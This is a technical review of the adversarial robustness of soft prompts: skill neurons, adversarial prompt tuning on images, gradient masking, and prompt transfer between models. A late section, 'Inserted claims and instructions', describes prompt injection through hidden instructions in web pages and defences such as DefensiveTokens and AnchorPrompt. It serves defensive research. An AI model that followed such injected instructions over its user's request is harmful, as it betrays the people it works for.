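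The SST-2 results are a bigger problem for this explanation. T5's skill neurons were again much more consistent than RoBERTa's, with a correlation of at least 0.57, yet the two models had almost the same adversarial accuracy. Consistent skill neurons are evidently not enough to make a model robust.

With only two models, other differences between them could also explain the pattern. For example, AdvGLUE's surrogate models were close relatives of RoBERTa. If attacks work by disrupting skill neurons, AdvGLUE's examples were selected for disrupting RoBERTa's, and they may have left T5's intact because they weren't selected to disrupt those.

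T5's inactive neurons rank near the bottom on every task, which could also explain much of its high correlation. If 30% of the neurons tied for last on both the ordinary and the adversarial set, the rank correlation would be about 0.65 even if the order of the other 70% were unrelated.

Ackermann and Ohmer anticipated this objection. They rescaled each model's correlations to account for T5's generally higher values, and T5 still showed a much stronger match between ordinary and adversarial versions of the same task. This is a good reply, because inactive neurons should raise T5's correlations between *all* pairs of tasks, but it doesn't address the choice of surrogates.

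#### How much of the predictivity is luck?

Predictivity is also noisy and inflated on test sets this small. It can't fall below 0.5, because the method may reverse a neuron's predictions, and it is the best result from 100 prompt tokens. If the tokens behaved independently, a neuron unrelated to the label would reach about 0.61 on 148 examples and about 0.66 on the 78 examples of adversarial QQP. Activations at different prompt tokens are probably correlated, so the real inflation is smaller.

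This matters for another of Ackermann and Ohmer's observations, that almost every neuron's predictivity on the adversarial sets was higher than the model's accuracy. RoBERTa's accuracy was below 50% on all three sets, and predictivity can't be below 50%, so this result was guaranteed for RoBERTa. T5's accuracy on QQP and QNLI was about 60%, which a neuron's predictivity could roughly match by chance.

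They reply that the most predictive neurons are more accurate than the model even before any reversal. But a model has tens of thousands of neurons, and if that many guessed independently on 78 examples, the luckiest would get about 73% right. The reply also doesn't seem to cover QNLI. Their appendix describes the neurons for that task as exclusively inhibitory, which should put the neurons' unreversed accuracy below 50%, while T5 got 60.1% of the adversarial examples right.

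Noise may also have pushed RoBERTa's correlations towards zero, but it doesn't easily explain the difference between the models, since T5's correlations come from the same examples.

#### Cause or symptom?

Even a perfect measurement of skill neurons would not show whether changes in them cause the model's errors or result from them. On ordinary text, a single skill neuron often predicts the label about as well as the whole model does, so a change to the input that flips the model's answer will usually flip the neuron too, whatever caused the error. Skill neurons are mostly in the upper layers, and the damage could start anywhere below them. The evidence from T5 and RoBERTa suggests where an attack's effects appear, but not why one altered word has such a large effect.

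### Is the weakness in the frozen model?

Ackermann and Ohmer suspect that the weakness arises in pretraining. Their comparison with fine-tuned models was uncontrolled, but the idea is plausible. If the lower layers turn "j0yless" into a vector very different from the one for "joyless", every method that leaves those layers unchanged will have the same weakness.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares models that use different vision encoders, the parts that turn a picture into vectors. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 255 reduced the photo-captioning score from 121.3 to 12.9. With FARE, an encoder trained to resist attacks, the score fell only from 108.7 to 67.2. The encoder's robustness carried over to the full system, although the system scored lower on clean images. Text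 models may behave differently.

#### The method of adaptation also matters

Raman and colleagues provide the best evidence that pretraining is only part of the explanation. They trained all the weights of the same pretrained RoBERTa-base in two ways. Standard fine-tuning adds randomly initialized output layers. The other method, model-tuning via prompts, adds a written template with a blank, such as "This movie is ___", and reads the label from the word the model puts there. It uses four templates per task and averages their scores. Despite its name, it isn't Lester and colleagues' prompt tuning, because the template is ordinary text and all the weights change.

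They then attacked each finished model directly, usually allowing changes to at most 10% of the words (30% on AG News). The table gives accuracies for two of the four attacks.

| Dataset | Test | New output layers | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Clean | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 40.2 | 46.9 |
| SST-2 | Misspellings | 45.2 | 50.5 |
| AG News | Clean | 94.5 | 94.3 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 42.9 | 51.5 |
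| AG News | Misspellings | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| BoolQ | Clean | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| BoolQ | TextFooler | 28.2 | 42.9 |
| BoolQ | Misspellings | 42.9 | 51.6 |

Across these datasets and all four attacks, the template models were 8 points more accurate on average. Both methods started from the same pretrained weights, so the difference must come from how each method adapted them.

The standard models lost an average of 36.3 points under attack and the template models lost 28.7, so changing the method removed only about a fifth of the loss. Some of the remaining loss may have come from attacks that made the text harder for anyone to judge. Raman and colleagues showed people BoolQ examples that had fooled a template model, and the participants gave the right label 74% of the time, compared with 85% for unaltered examples.

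#### Why did the templates help?

The wording of the templates seems to have mattered little. Replacing BoolQ's answer words with the names "jack" and "john" lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 42.9% to 42.1%. Even a template of random words kept most of the advantage.

The number of templates mattered more. On BoolQ, one template raised accuracy under TextFooler from 28.2% to 35.9%, and four raised it to 42.9%. So nearly half of the gain came from averaging, probably because a change that misleads the model with one template may not mislead it with another.

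The new output layers appear to explain much of the rest. When Raman and colleagues removed one large, randomly initialised layer from the standard model, without adding a template, accuracy under TextFooler rose to 37.4%, slightly above the result with one template. They suspect that training randomly initialised layers distorts what the model learned in pretraining.

They also trained versions of RoBERTa that had never been pretrained, and the single template gave these models no advantage. They conclude that templates help because filling in a blank matches the pretraining task. The same experiment counts against a literal reading of Ackermann and Ohmer's claim that the weakness arises in pretraining. On AG News, the standard model without pretraining reached 89.5% on clean text but only 13.4% under TextFooler. With pretraining, it reached 94.5% and about 43%, so pretraining made the model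 much less fragile but still left a large weakness.

These results don't apply directly to soft prompts, because both main methods changed all the weights. But prompt tuning on RoBERTa already has the features that Raman and colleagues credit for the improvement, since it adds no output layers and predicts the label by filling in a blank. Ackermann and Ohmer's prompts still did badly, which suggests that the frozen model causes a good part of their fragility. We can't tell how much, because AdvGLUE and a direct attack are different tests.

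### Can a fixed prompt discount one altered word?

The way prompts act on attention may also make them vulnerable to adversarial inputs. In the first attention layer, a prompt takes a share of each head's attention but leaves the ratios of attention between the input tokens unchanged. The following example shows how this could cause the vulnerability in a single head. It is based on the algebra of Petrov and colleagues, not on experiments with deep networks.

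Take the film review with the altered word, "A slow, j0yless film with a wooden lead." Suppose that a head attends only to "wooden" and "j0yless", with exponentiated scores of 4 and 6. It reads "wooden" correctly as −1 (unfavourable) but misreads "j0yless" as +1. The shares are 0.4 and 0.6, and the output is

$$0.4 \times (-1) + 0.6 \times (+1) = +0.2,$$

so the review counts as favourable.

Now add a prompt token with an exponentiated score of 10. It takes half of the attention, which leaves 0.2 for "wooden" and 0.3 for "j0yless". The two words together now contribute +0.1, and the sign is still wrong. The prompt can correct it by adding a fixed value of its own. With a value of −0.4, the output becomes

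$$0.1 + 0.5 \times (-0.4) = -0.1.$$

But the prompt makes the same correction to every review with these total scores. In a favourable review, for example, the head might assign "charming" a value of +1 with a score of 6 and "slow" a value of −1 with a score of 4. This review also goes from +0.2 to −0.1, so the model now misclassifies it. The prompt has shifted the head's output towards "unfavourable" without reducing the influence of the altered word.

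Fine-tuning could change the weights that produce the scores. If it lowered the score of "j0yless" from 6 to 1, the shares would be 0.8 and 0.2, and the output would be −0.6. The favourable review would keep its output of +0.2, as long as the change didn't affect the scores of its words.

#### What changes in deeper models

A deeper model gives the prompt more ways to act. Petrov and colleagues worked out what a prompt token in one attention layer does to the scores in the next, in a simplified model with nothing between the layers. Write $\alpha_i$ for the prompt's share of attention at position $i$, $t_i$ for the first layer's output there without the prompt, $\mu$ for the fixed vector that the prompt adds, and $H$ for the second layer's attention weights. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is then proportional to

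$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^\top H\mu + \alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^\top H\mu + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j.$$

The part that contains $\mu^\top H t_j$ depends on the token receiving attention. If the first layer gives misspelt words a shared feature, a suitable $\mu$ could lower the score of every token with that feature. A prompt could therefore learn to discount misspelt words from the second layer onwards. In this simplified model, however, the prompt can't change $H$, which determines how the contents of two positions combine to produce a score.

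In models like RoBERTa, prompt positions can attend to the text that follows them, which a prompt at the front of a decoder-only model can't do. *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (2023) analyses a single layer in which a trained prompt vector $q$ sets the attention over the input tokens through the scores $Xq$, where each row of $X$ is one token. Training $q$ directly changes how much the prompt position takes from each token. The prompt could therefore also gather a summary that leaves out the altered word, and later layers could use that summary.

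Evidence from a newer model also shows that a prompt does more than add the same correction to every input. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, trained soft prompts for Gemma 2 2B, a decoder-only model, to assign up to five labels to online comments. They then removed the prompt and tried to reproduce its effect by adjusting the model's state after the last layer. Adding the same vector for every comment brought no improvement. A correction calculated from each comment's state recovered 89% of the prompt's gain, so the effect depended on the input. They didn't test altered comments, so the result doesn't show whether a prompt can make a model discount a particular word.

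There is some evidence that no prompt can produce certain behaviours in a model whose weights are frozen. Genewein and colleagues pretrained small models to predict coin flips, with a new coin of random bias for each sequence. A soft prompt of six vectors was enough to adapt the model to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. No prompt adapted it optimally to an even mixture of two coins, one at 20% and the other at 80%, although training the weights could. In their theory, a prompt acts as evidence that tends to narrow the model's predictions to those for a single coin. One prompt might likewise fail to serve both ordinary and altered text if the two require different treatment, as the two coins do. Nobody has shown that they do, and results from a small coin-flip model may not hold for T5.

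### An experiment to separate the explanations

A good test would adapt one pretrained model in three separate ways, with a soft prompt, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. All three versions should predict the label by filling in the same blank, so that new output layers don't affect the results. The researchers would attack each version separately, with the same number of attempts, and have people discard any alterations that changed the input's meaning.

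If the weakness comes from the pretrained model and persists through adaptation, the three versions should lose similar amounts of accuracy, and alterations that cause errors in one should often cause errors in the others. A much larger loss for the soft prompt would mean that training the weights, even on ordinary text, fixes something a prompt can't.

Researchers could test the role of skill neurons by running the model with its soft prompt on an altered sentence while setting the skill neurons to the activations they had on the original. If this restores the right answer, and doing the same to an equal number of other active neurons does not, the attack works through the skill neurons. Repeating the test one layer at a time, from the lowest layer up, would show whether the damage starts in the skill neurons or comes from lower layers.

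This test also needs alterations of the same size that don't fool the model. Aleksandrov and colleagues found that even meaningless padding in a prompt substantially changes a model's internal states, so a change in activations alone isn't evidence of what caused an error.

To test the attention explanation, the researchers could manually reduce every head's attention to the altered word and see whether the right answer returns. If it does, discounting that word is enough to defeat the attack, and they could then test whether a prompt can learn to do this. They could train a soft prompt on altered examples and, separately, use LoRA to adapt only the weights that set the attention scores, with the same examples and the same number of trained values. If only LoRA learned to resist new attacks, that would be good evidence of a limit on prompts. If both did, the original prompts were probably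 fragile because their training data contained no altered words.

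## Can a soft prompt be trained to resist adversarial inputs?

Ordinary prompt tuning trains only on unaltered inputs, so an obvious way to make a soft prompt more resistant is to train it on altered inputs too. Adversarial prompt tuning does this by searching, at every training step, for input changes that mislead the model with its current prompt. Most of this research uses images because small changes are much easier to search for in pixels than in words.

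### The training problem

Write $P$ for the prompt, $f$ for the frozen model, $x$ for an input with correct label $y$, and $L$ for the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input. Training looks for the prompt that solves

$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(P,\,x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

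The inner maximization finds the input change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization finds the prompt that makes this worst-case loss lowest on average. The condition $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$ means that no single value in the input may change by more than $\epsilon$.

For images, researchers often set $\epsilon$ to 1/255 or 4/255. Image files store each pixel's red, green and blue values as numbers from 0 to 255, so these bounds let the attacker change each number by up to one or four. People can rarely see such changes. But the attacker can change every number at once, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them.

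The settings in *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) show what one training step involves when the bound is 4/255.

1. Run the model on a batch of images with the current prompt in place, and backpropagate to the pixels to find which way each number should move to raise the loss.
2. Move every number by 2⅔ in that direction.
3. Repeat this twice from the altered images, cutting back any total change of more than four.
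4. Keep the altered images fixed and update the prompt on them, as in ordinary prompt tuning.

Each training step takes four forward and backward passes through the model instead of one. The three rounds of search find a damaging change, but not necessarily the worst one, so Chen and colleagues test with 100 smaller rounds from a random starting point.

### Early work on text

The search doesn't carry over directly to text, where an attacker has to swap whole tokens. A trainer can shift the embeddings instead, but the shifted vectors usually don't correspond to any text a person could type.

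In 2022, Yang and Liu avoided this search with robust prefix-tuning, a defence that acts at test time. The method uses the frozen model's activations on correctly classified training texts as a standard. For each batch of new texts, it adds a small extra prefix to the original one and tunes the extra prefix to bring the activations closer to that standard. Yang and Liu reported large gains against five kinds of attack, with little change in clean accuracy.

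The defence needs extra optimisation for every batch. It also changes the system after the input arrives, so testing an attack on the original prefix alone would not reveal the worst case. An attacker who knew about the extra tuning could search for texts that still caused errors after it.

### Robustness that disappeared under a better attack

The same testing problem has produced very misleading results for images. In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) combined prompt tuning with existing defences on a vision transformer with 86 million weights. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, much as a language model turns each token into a vector. The prompt vectors go in front of the patch vectors.

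They tested two defences, standard adversarial training and TRADES, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. TRADES also penalises the model when its predictions for the altered and original images differ. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly. The first two attacks calculate their changes to the images without the prompt, and the last one uses it.

| Vectors placed at | Defence | Clean | Many steps, prompt ignored | One step, prompt ignored | Many steps, prompt included |
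|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Adversarial training | 93.2 | 87.6 | 78.9 | 1.2 |
| Every layer | Adversarial training | 94.8 | 90.3 | 82.5 | 3.0 |
| Input | TRADES | 89.8 | 84.9 | 79.7 | 1.0 |
| Every layer | TRADES | 92.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 3.2 |

In the first row, robust accuracy appears to be 87.6% but is really no higher than 1.2%. Random guessing would get 10%.

The mistake was to calculate the attack from $\nabla_x f(x)$, the gradient of the model without its prompt. The system in use computes $f(P,x)$, where $P$ is the prompt, and its gradient can point in a different direction. A change to the input that raises the loss without the prompt may have little effect with it, or may lower the loss. Training used the same gradient, so the prompt learned to resist attacks designed for the model without it.

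Eskandar and colleagues describe this as gradient masking, where an attacker's gradients don't lead to damaging changes even though such changes exist. For example, a defence might round every pixel value before the image reaches the model. A tiny change then usually doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack stalls, but a slightly larger change can still cause a wrong output.

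One sign of masking is that an attack with a single large step does more damage than one with many small steps. When gradients are useful, an attack with many steps should do at least as much damage, because its direction can be adjusted after each step. The single-step attack did more damage in all four rows of the table.

The defences can also be tested with attacks that don't need the system's gradients. RayS, which searches using only the system's answers, reduced the two defences with vectors at every layer to 5.1% and 11.7%. AdaEA, which uses other models to work out its changes to the input, left both at about 66%.

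"Masking" is a slightly misleading name for this case, though, because attacks that used the complete system's gradients worked very well, as the last column shows. The original test was more like AdvGLUE, with the bare model as the surrogate.

### What remains when training includes the prompt

Eskandar and colleagues' own method, ADAPT, includes the prompt in every step of the search, in training as well as testing. Its loss adds two terms,

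$$L_{\text{ADAPT}} = L\big(f(P,x),\,y\big) + \lambda L_{\text{adv}},$$

where the first is for the original image and the second for the altered one. In one version, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the altered image. In the other, it measures how far the model's predictions for the two images differ.

On CIFAR-10, the first version scored 79.1% on clean images and 38.3% under the many-step attack that includes the prompt. The second scored 68.4% and 40.2%. Both scores under attack are well above 3%, but fine-tuning all the weights with TRADES did better, with 84.0% on clean images and 54.2% under attack.

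AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, reduced the accuracy of the two ADAPT versions to 19.9% and 18.1%, while the fully fine-tuned model kept 36.5%. Training the prompt against one attack method therefore only partly protected it against others.

An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so the lowest score is the one that matters. The next table gives the lowest score across three attacks: the many-step attack, AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tries to make the model rank a wrong class above the right one. The table uses the first version of ADAPT. MART is an older defence that gives extra weight to examples the model gets wrong, here combined with prompts.

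| Dataset | Classes | Prompts with MART | Prompts with ADAPT | Full fine-tuning with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9.6 | 19.9 | 36.5 |
| Imagenette | 10 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 16.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 10.0 |

Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On Imagenette, ADAPT and the older defence have the same robust accuracy, only slightly better than guessing, but ADAPT's clean accuracy is much higher (60.0% against 44.2%). Full fine-tuning has a clear lead on CIFAR-10 but a small one on the other two datasets, so training the weights isn't a complete solution either.

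#### How much of this can a soft prompt do alone?

ADAPT's results come from training much more than a soft prompt. The method trains vectors at every layer, the final classifier, and the patch embedding, which turns patches into vectors. The patch embedding accounts for about 590,000 of the 820,000 trained values.

When Eskandar and colleagues trained only input vectors and the classifier, the first version classified 44.7% of clean images and 15.2% of attacked ones correctly. The second classified 39.8% and 9.5% correctly. Ordinary prompt tuning does well on CIFAR-10, so training for resistance to attacks cut clean accuracy by about half and added very little robustness.

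The number of trained values doesn't fully explain this. In a further test, the total stayed at 96 trained vectors, spread over different numbers of layers. With all 96 at the first layer, robust accuracy was 18.3%. It rose to 21.1% with 48 at each of two layers and to 24.8% with 24 at each of four, then stayed at about 25% with more layers, up to all 12. Clean accuracy rose in the same way, from 27.3% to about 40%.

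Eskandar and colleagues suspect that input vectors leave a fragile feature extractor unchanged, while vectors at later layers modify it. This supports the idea that much of a soft prompt's fragility comes from the frozen model. The evidence comes from images, but the comparison is well controlled.

### Does robustness carry over to new classes?

The 2024 ADAPT paper trained and tested its prompts on the same classes, so its results can't show whether a robust prompt stays robust on new classes. Chen and colleagues studied this with an unrelated 2026 method also called ADAPT, short for "Adversarial DisentAngled Prompt Tuning".

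Their experiments use CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text. CLIP encodes each class name, usually within a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", as a vector $t_c$. It then assigns a picture to the class whose $t_c$ has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's vector $z(x)$. Prompt tuning replaces the words before the class name with learned vectors, so the same prompt can be reused for classes it was not trained on.

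When the prompt is only in the text encoder, an altered picture produces the same vector $z(x)$ whatever the prompt is. The prompt can only move the class vectors that CLIP compares with $z(x)$, so robust image features must come from the image encoder. Chen and colleagues start from TeCoA, a version of CLIP whose image encoder already had adversarial training.

They split each of 11 datasets into seen and unseen classes and trained on 16 images per seen class. The table gives average accuracies, and the attacks are bounded by 4/255. APT, an earlier adversarial prompt tuning method, uses only text prompts, while FAP puts prompts in both encoders.

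| Method | Seen, clean | Seen, attacked | Unseen, clean | Unseen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA with written prompts | 44.5 | 14.6 | 42.2 | 16.1 |
| APT | 58.6 | 27.4 | 30.1 | 11.0 |
| 2026 ADAPT | 60.0 | 27.5 | 39.0 | 15.7 |
| FAP | 58.0 | 28.0 | 39.8 | 16.2 |
| 2026 ADAPT, both encoders | 56.8 | 28.5 | 41.4 | 17.8 |

APT nearly doubled robust accuracy on the seen classes but lowered it on the unseen ones. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, the loss on attacked images of unseen classes rose during training, while the loss for seen classes stayed stable. Chen and colleagues call this robust generalisation overfitting.

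APT is less robust than TeCoA on unseen classes, but much of the difference seems to come from lower accuracy in general. Its robust accuracy there is 32% lower, and its clean accuracy is 29% lower. Some of the difference may be specific to robustness, because on Caltech101 the gap between the losses on attacked and clean images widened during training.

#### Training a prompt away from shortcuts

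Chen and colleagues blame shortcuts, which are features that separate the seen classes well but mean little for other classes. In their artificial two-feature problem, the classes are 3 units apart on a meaningful feature and 6 units apart on a shortcut, so ordinary adversarial prompt tuning relies mainly on the shortcut. The shortcut is reversed in the new classes, and robust accuracy falls to 0%.

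To prevent this, ADAPT (2026) trains a small pool of decoy prompts alongside the target prompt that people will use. Each training step first alters the images to fool the target prompt. It then trains one randomly chosen decoy to classify those images correctly while moving the decoy's class vectors away from those of the written prompts, which should make the decoy rely on shortcuts.

The target prompt trains on the same images, with the loss

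$$L_{\text{ce}} + \beta\,\lVert t_{\text{target}} - t_{\text{written}}\rVert_1 + \lambda \cos^2\!\big(\bar t_{\text{target}},\, \bar t_{\text{decoy}}\big).$$

$L_{\text{ce}}$ is the classification loss. The second term keeps the class vectors close to those of the written prompts. The third pushes the target prompt's average class vector towards a right angle with the decoy's. The decoys are no longer needed after training.

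This raised APT's robust accuracy on unseen classes from 11.0% to 15.7%. A version without the decoy penalty reached 13.2%, so nearly half of the gain came from staying close to the written prompts. A version without the closeness penalty reached 12.5%.

But 15.7% is below the 16.1% that TeCoA gets without any prompt training, so the text-only method mainly avoids damaging robustness the encoder already had. The version with prompts in both encoders beats TeCoA by 1.6 points, but by only 0.6 points (13.8% against 13.2%) under AutoAttack on ten of the datasets. On seen classes, by contrast, both versions have almost twice TeCoA's robust accuracy, so adversarial prompt tuning mostly helps on the classes in its training data.

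Chen and colleagues also prove that a target prompt will resist changes in shortcut features if it stays close enough to the written prompts and far enough from the shortcuts. The proof assumes that image features divide cleanly into a meaningful part and a shortcut part, and that the meaningful part alone separates the new classes by a large enough margin. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a prompt.

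### Prompts that change with each image

A fixed prompt may be unable to discount the altered part of a given input. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed prompt and trains two small networks between CLIP's two encoders, which stay frozen.

The first network turns the class descriptions, initially "a photo of a" and the class name, into vectors that go in front of the image patches. The second uses the resulting image vector to adjust the text prompt for that image. The first network then turns the new text prompt into new image prompts. One round is enough because further rounds hardly change the result. The method also makes 32 randomly altered copies of each image and averages the predictions, giving more weight to copies that agree with one another.

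On DTD, a set of texture photographs, the method did best with six learned text vectors. After training on 16 images per class, it scored 65.66% on clean images and 60.22% on images attacked with a bound of 1/255. With the default four vectors, it scored 62.88% and 57.57%. Over 11 datasets, the default version averaged 65.1% under attack, compared with 34.6% for FAP.

Those robust accuracies fall sharply in Liu and colleagues' adaptive test. The views are random, so the gradient from one run is a noisy estimate of the average gradient. The adaptive attack therefore draws new views at each step and averages the gradients from several draws. All the attacks in the table have a bound of 1/255.

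| Training | Dataset | Clean | Standard attack | Adaptive attack, 4 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | DTD | 44.9 | 39.0 | 28.7 |
| ImageNet only | Caltech101 | 91.1 | 86.9 | 73.1 |
| 16 images per class | DTD | 62.9 | 57.6 | 19.3 |
| 16 images per class | Caltech101 | 95.7 | 92.0 | 60.4 |

With training on DTD itself, two-thirds of the apparent robust accuracy disappears. Most of the drop occurs even with a single draw per step, which leaves 22.9%, so the standard attack must have had another weakness besides its handling of gradient noise.

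Liu and colleagues argue that the method's gains are not due to masked gradients, because it still beats R-TPT, another defence that averages views, in every adaptive test. These results support the claim that the method is better than R-TPT, but not its high scores under the standard attack. Its lead over R-TPT also varies widely. On DTD, the lead is 16.0 points for the version trained on ImageNet and 2.0 points for the version trained on DTD.

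Two other results suggest that the standard attack was too weak. Repeating it from up to eight starting points, with training on 16 images per class, lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 37.8% on DTD and from 85.2% to 54.9% on a set of pet photographs. Liu and colleagues report 47.3% accuracy on DTD under the wider bound of 4/255. An attacker with that bound can use every change allowed at 1/255, and the adaptive attack at 1/255 left only 19.3% accuracy, so the true accuracy at 4/255 can't be higher than about 19%.

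Much of the apparent robustness may come from the views rather than the prompts. Using only one view reduced accuracy on DTD at 4/255 from 47.3% to 10.3%. With both networks and the starting description switched off, the system still scored 84.5% on attacked Caltech101 images, compared with 92.0% for the full method. Plain CLIP scored 14.7% in a similar test, so the reduced system was presumably still averaging views.

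The adaptive test does show some transfer. The version trained only on ImageNet kept 28.7% on DTD and 73.1% on Caltech101, both higher than after training on those datasets. R-TPT, which isn't trained in advance, kept 12.8% and 45.8%. Training on ImageNet may therefore have produced some robustness that carries over to other datasets, and further training on a few images may have reduced it. Liu and colleagues also report 54.9% robust accuracy on unseen classes against FAP's 21.9%, but that comparison uses the standard attack.

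### Inserted claims and instructions

Attackers often add text to a language model's input instead of altering what is already there. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or document that the model reads, hoping the model will follow it instead of the user's request. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) trains a soft prompt to make the model ignore such instructions. It adds a few new tokens to the vocabulary and trains only their embeddings. A developer can leave the tokens out when security matters less, and the model then works exactly as before. The tokens stopped nearly all hand-written injections, but injections optimised by a search still often succeeded.

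*AnchorPrompt* (Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that answer multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. It trains eight vectors and places them between the embedded recording and the question, where they can respond to the recording, which they could not do at the very front.

Training the prompt does not require labeled answers. The frozen model first answers each question using the clean recording, and the prompt is then trained to make the model give the same answer when the input is disturbed. The disturbances include noise, silenced stretches, a voice speaking a wrong option, and a written sentence such as "Context: this recording is believed to contain crow." For complete silence or extreme noise, the target answer is that the model cannot tell.

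The table shows accuracy on SAKURA, a set of questions about animals, emotions, gender and language, without and with the trained prompt.

| Model | Clean | False written claim | False spoken claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 65.9 → 75.1 | 27.4 → 73.2 | 29.5 → 68.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 73.0 → 79.3 | 36.8 → 80.2 | 40.0 → 73.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68.2 → 67.0 | 8.2 → 67.2 | 21.8 → 52.1 |

The gains against false written claims were also large on two other benchmarks, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.2 points. Part of the rise in clean accuracy comes from fewer refusals, as Qwen2.5-Omni declined to answer 16.2% of the clean SAKURA questions before training and almost none afterwards. A written instruction in the same position, telling the model to rely on the audible evidence, did not help against false claims and lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy further, to 17.2%.

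These prompts may train a model to reject the false claim instead of ignoring it. Audio Flamingo 3 changed its answer to about a fifth of the SAKURA questions when the false sentence was present, but its accuracy barely changed (67.0% and 67.2%), so some of its wrong answers must have become right. This could happen if the model avoids whichever option the sentence names, since the inserted claims in training were always wrong. Adding sentences that name the *right* option would test this. A model that ignores the sentence would score about the same as on clean inputs, and one that rejects it would do worse.

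Mousavi and colleagues tested transfer to reordered answer options and a one-second echo, neither of which was in the training data. They measured how often the model kept the answer it gave to the clean input. The trained prompt raised this rate by an average of 2.2 points for reordering and 1.3 points for the echo across three models and three benchmarks. It raised the rate by 42.7 points for false written claims.

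The difference is partly due to the starting points. Without the prompt, the models kept their answers in about 78% of cases for both new disturbances, compared with 40% for false written claims. Sound quality may also be harder to compensate for, since the prompt raised consistency under moderate noise by only 3.5 points on average, even though the training data included noise.

Neither new disturbance is an attack, so the results don't support the stronger claim in *AnchorPrompt* that the method transfers to unseen attacks. The false written claims came from seven prewritten templates. A direct test would search for sentences or sounds that mislead the model while it uses the trained prompt, and would include commands as well as false claims.

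## Does a soft prompt work on a different model?

Copying a soft prompt from one model to another usually fails, even if both models are good at the task. A prompt vector is a list of numbers, and the model's weights determine what each number does. Suppose one model uses the first number in its embeddings for how favourable a word is and the second for how formal it is, while another model swaps them. Both can classify reviews equally well, but a vector that pushes the first model towards "negative" only represents lower formality in the second. Real models spread such properties over many numbers, and training two models separately does nothing to make them arrange these properties in the same way.

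To test direct copying, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, trained a two-layer model to imitate the 32-layer Llama2-7b, tuned prompts on the small model, and used them unchanged on the large one. The table shows the large model's accuracy.

| Task | No prompt | Copied prompt | Prompt trained on Llama2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 78.7 | 55.3 | 94.8 |
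| Tweets (sentiment) | 44.5 | 41.7 | 72.0 |
| AriseTV (news topics) | 76.6 | 54.2 | 93.5 |
| MPQA (opinions) | 53.1 | 33.0 | 92.4 |

On all four tasks, the copied prompt did worse than no prompt, even though it came from a model built to resemble the target.

### Training a projector between two models

Su and colleagues tried to convert prompts with a projector, a small network that takes a prompt for one model and produces a prompt for another. Their hardest test went from RoBERTa-large to T5-XXL. The projector joins the 100 source vectors into one long vector $\mathbf{P}^s$ and computes

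$$\tilde{\mathbf{P}}^s = W_2\,\sigma(W_1\mathbf{P}^s + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. It then cuts the result into 100 vectors for T5-XXL.

Su and colleagues list an embedding width of 1,024 for both the source model and T5-XXL. The source prompts therefore had the right shape for T5-XXL, and only the meaning of their values differed between the models. At a width of 1,024, the projector has about 157 million weights, roughly 1,500 times as many values as the prompt it converts. The T5-XXL that Lester and colleagues used has a width of 4,096, probably because it is a later release.

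They trained the projector in two ways, each time on a single task. Distance minimising reduces $\lVert\tilde{\mathbf{P}}^s - \mathbf{P}^t\rVert_2$, the distance between the projected prompt $\tilde{\mathbf{P}}^s$ and a prompt $\mathbf{P}^t$ already trained on T5-XXL for the same task. Task tuning puts the projected prompt into T5-XXL, measures the loss on labelled examples, and backpropagates it through the frozen model to update the projector's weights.

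The next table shows accuracies on T5-XXL for projectors trained on laptop reviews or on MNLI. "Distance" and "task" refer to the two training methods.

| Target task | Own prompt | Random prompt | Laptop, distance | Laptop, task | MNLI, distance | MNLI, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop reviews | 76.6 | 19.8 | 76.6 | 80.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Restaurant reviews | 88.1 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 85.7 | 18.3 | 17.0 |
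| SST-2 | 97.4 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 89.3 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| MNLI | 90.5 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 90.5 | 89.8 |
| QNLI | 95.2 | 49.3 | 48.1 | 50.7 | 49.0 | 82.7 |
| SNLI | 93.4 | 31.9 | 32.8 | 33.6 | 32.9 | 88.2 |
| QQP | 90.0 | 36.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Justice | 92.5 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 51.6 | 49.0 | 50.0 |

Distance minimising works only for the task the projector was trained on. This isn't surprising, because a matching pair of prompts for one task gives the projector very little information about where to map prompts for other tasks.

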